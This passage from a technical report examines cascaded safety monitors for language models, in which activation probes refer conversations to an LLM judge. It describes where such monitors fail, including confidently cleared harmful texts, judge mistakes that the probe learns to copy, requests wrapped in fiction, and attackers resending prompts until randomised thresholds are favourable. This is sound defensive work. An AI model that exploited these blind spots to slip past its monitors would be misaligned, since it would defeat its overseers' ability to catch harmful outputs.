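These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic averaged two classifiers of similar strength, both trained for one narrow subject, whereas Karne's probes were trained on 3,000 general prompts and were much weaker than the best guard. Averaging a good score with a much worse one can easily make it worse. A developer can't assume that a probe and a judge will each catch attacks the other misses, and has to test whether they do on attacks that the guarded model would answer.

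### Harmful texts that never reach the judge

A cascade misses every harmful text that the probe doesn't refer to the judge, however accurate the judge is. If the probe refers 90% of harmful texts and the judge catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and a perfect judge would raise that only to 90%.

Pona and colleagues give an example from a cascade with a probe on Llama-3.2-1B. A user asks how to damage someone's car, and the assistant describes forcing a tyre iron into the tyre. The probe gave the conversation a confident low-stakes score. That score was so far from the median that the conversation ranked 100th of 128 for referral to the judge, Gemma-3-27B, and only about 25 could be referred. The judge would have scored it as almost certainly high-stakes. The cascade did refer a harmless report on a wrist scan, which the probe had classified correctly and the judge misclassified.

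The simplest remedy is to set a low threshold for the first stage. For its first cascade, Anthropic set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from its own red teaming. That protects against attacks similar to those, but Karne's results suggest that the protection is limited against other attacks. Even when the threshold on Gemma's harm signal was low enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, it missed half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

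A developer can also send the judge a random sample of the texts that the probe clears. Suppose a million conversations a day include 100 harmful ones, and the probe clears 10 of them. Judging a random 1% of the cleared texts costs about $5 a day and finds one of these harmful conversations every ten days on average. This is nearly worthless as protection but quite good as an alarm, because if a new jailbreak spreads and the probe clears 1,000 harmful conversations a day, the sample will contain about ten of them. The sample should be used in addition to fixed thresholds. Kramár and colleagues warn that if thresholds are chosen at random, an attacker can resend a prompt until the thresholds are favourable.

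Another remedy is to base referral on a text's subject. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's cascade for biology, in which the first stage checks only whether a text is about biology. An attacker who disguises a request's purpose still has to disguise its subject to avoid the second stage. However, harmless biology texts, such as students' homework, also go to the second stage.

Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict how much the judge would help. For each labelled text, they compute

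value of referral = judge's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

This value is close to +1 for the car conversation and −0.95 for the wrist scan. The second probe learns to predict it from activations, and the cascade refers the texts with high predictions. With 35% of texts referred, AUROC was 4.0 percentage points higher than with referral by distance from the median. The method also helped when the judge was Llama-3.2-1B, which was worse than the first probe, because the cascade stopped referring at about 35% of texts even with a budget of 80%. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true value for the stronger judge. They also come from the same activations as the first probe's scores, so both probes may miss a harmful request whose activations look harmless.

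The same concern applies to cascades made entirely of probes. Oldfield and colleagues designed their polynomial classifier so that it can compute the higher powers only for difficult texts. *D²-Monitor* (2026) does something similar for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps. It passes a text to a stronger probe when the first probe's scores stay near the decision boundary during those steps. Both methods avoid running a second language model, but they also lose its independent assessment of the text.

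### What a cascade does to the need for labels

A probe that works alone needs a precise boundary, since every harmless text on the wrong side is a false alarm. The first stage of a cascade can be much cruder, as long as it refers nearly all the harmful texts. On the same bell-curve assumptions, the table shows how much ordinary traffic a probe must refer in order to pass on 95% of harmful texts, and what the $0.0005 judge then costs at a million conversations a day:

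| Probe's AUROC | Harmless traffic referred | Judge's daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 56% | $279 |
| 0.92 | 36% | $181 |
| 0.98 | 9% | $44 |

Extra training labels therefore mostly reduce the cost of running the judge. If 2,000 labels at $2 each raise the probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98, they save $137 a day and recover their cost in about a month. A developer with few labels can start by sending a wide range of uncertain probe scores to the judge and narrow that range as labels accumulate.

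Checking the first stage takes more labels than training a crude probe. By the rule of three, 32 new harmful examples with no misses still allow a miss rate of up to about 9%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300. Pona and colleagues tested a cascade without making this kind of allowance for chance. They aimed for 80% accuracy and accepted any threshold that reached it on the calibration data, but the cascade fell short on new data in 44% of trials. Requiring thresholds to pass a statistical test cut this to 6%, but in a third of trials no threshold passed.

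The judge can supply many of the probe's training labels. At the prices used here, labeling 10,000 conversations costs $5 with the judge and $20,000 with people. Anthropic trained its probe on another classifier's scores, though yes-or-no labels from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about as well. A random sample of 10,000 conversations may contain only one that is harmful, so the developer still has to write, generate or collect harmful examples for the judge to label.

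A probe trained this way copies the judge's consistent mistakes. Random errors in the labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples. But if the judge always passes requests wrapped in fiction, the probe learns to treat them as harmless and clears them before they reach the judge. A better judge then won't catch these requests until the developer relabels the data and retrains the probe. The shared mistakes also reduce the gain from averaging the two classifiers' scores.

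In normal operation, the judge labels only the texts that the probe refers to it, so a probe retrained on those labels never learns from the harmful texts it confidently cleared. Labeling a random sample of cleared texts as well supplies these missing examples. Having a person review a few hundred of the judge's labels can also reveal mistakes before the probe is trained on them.
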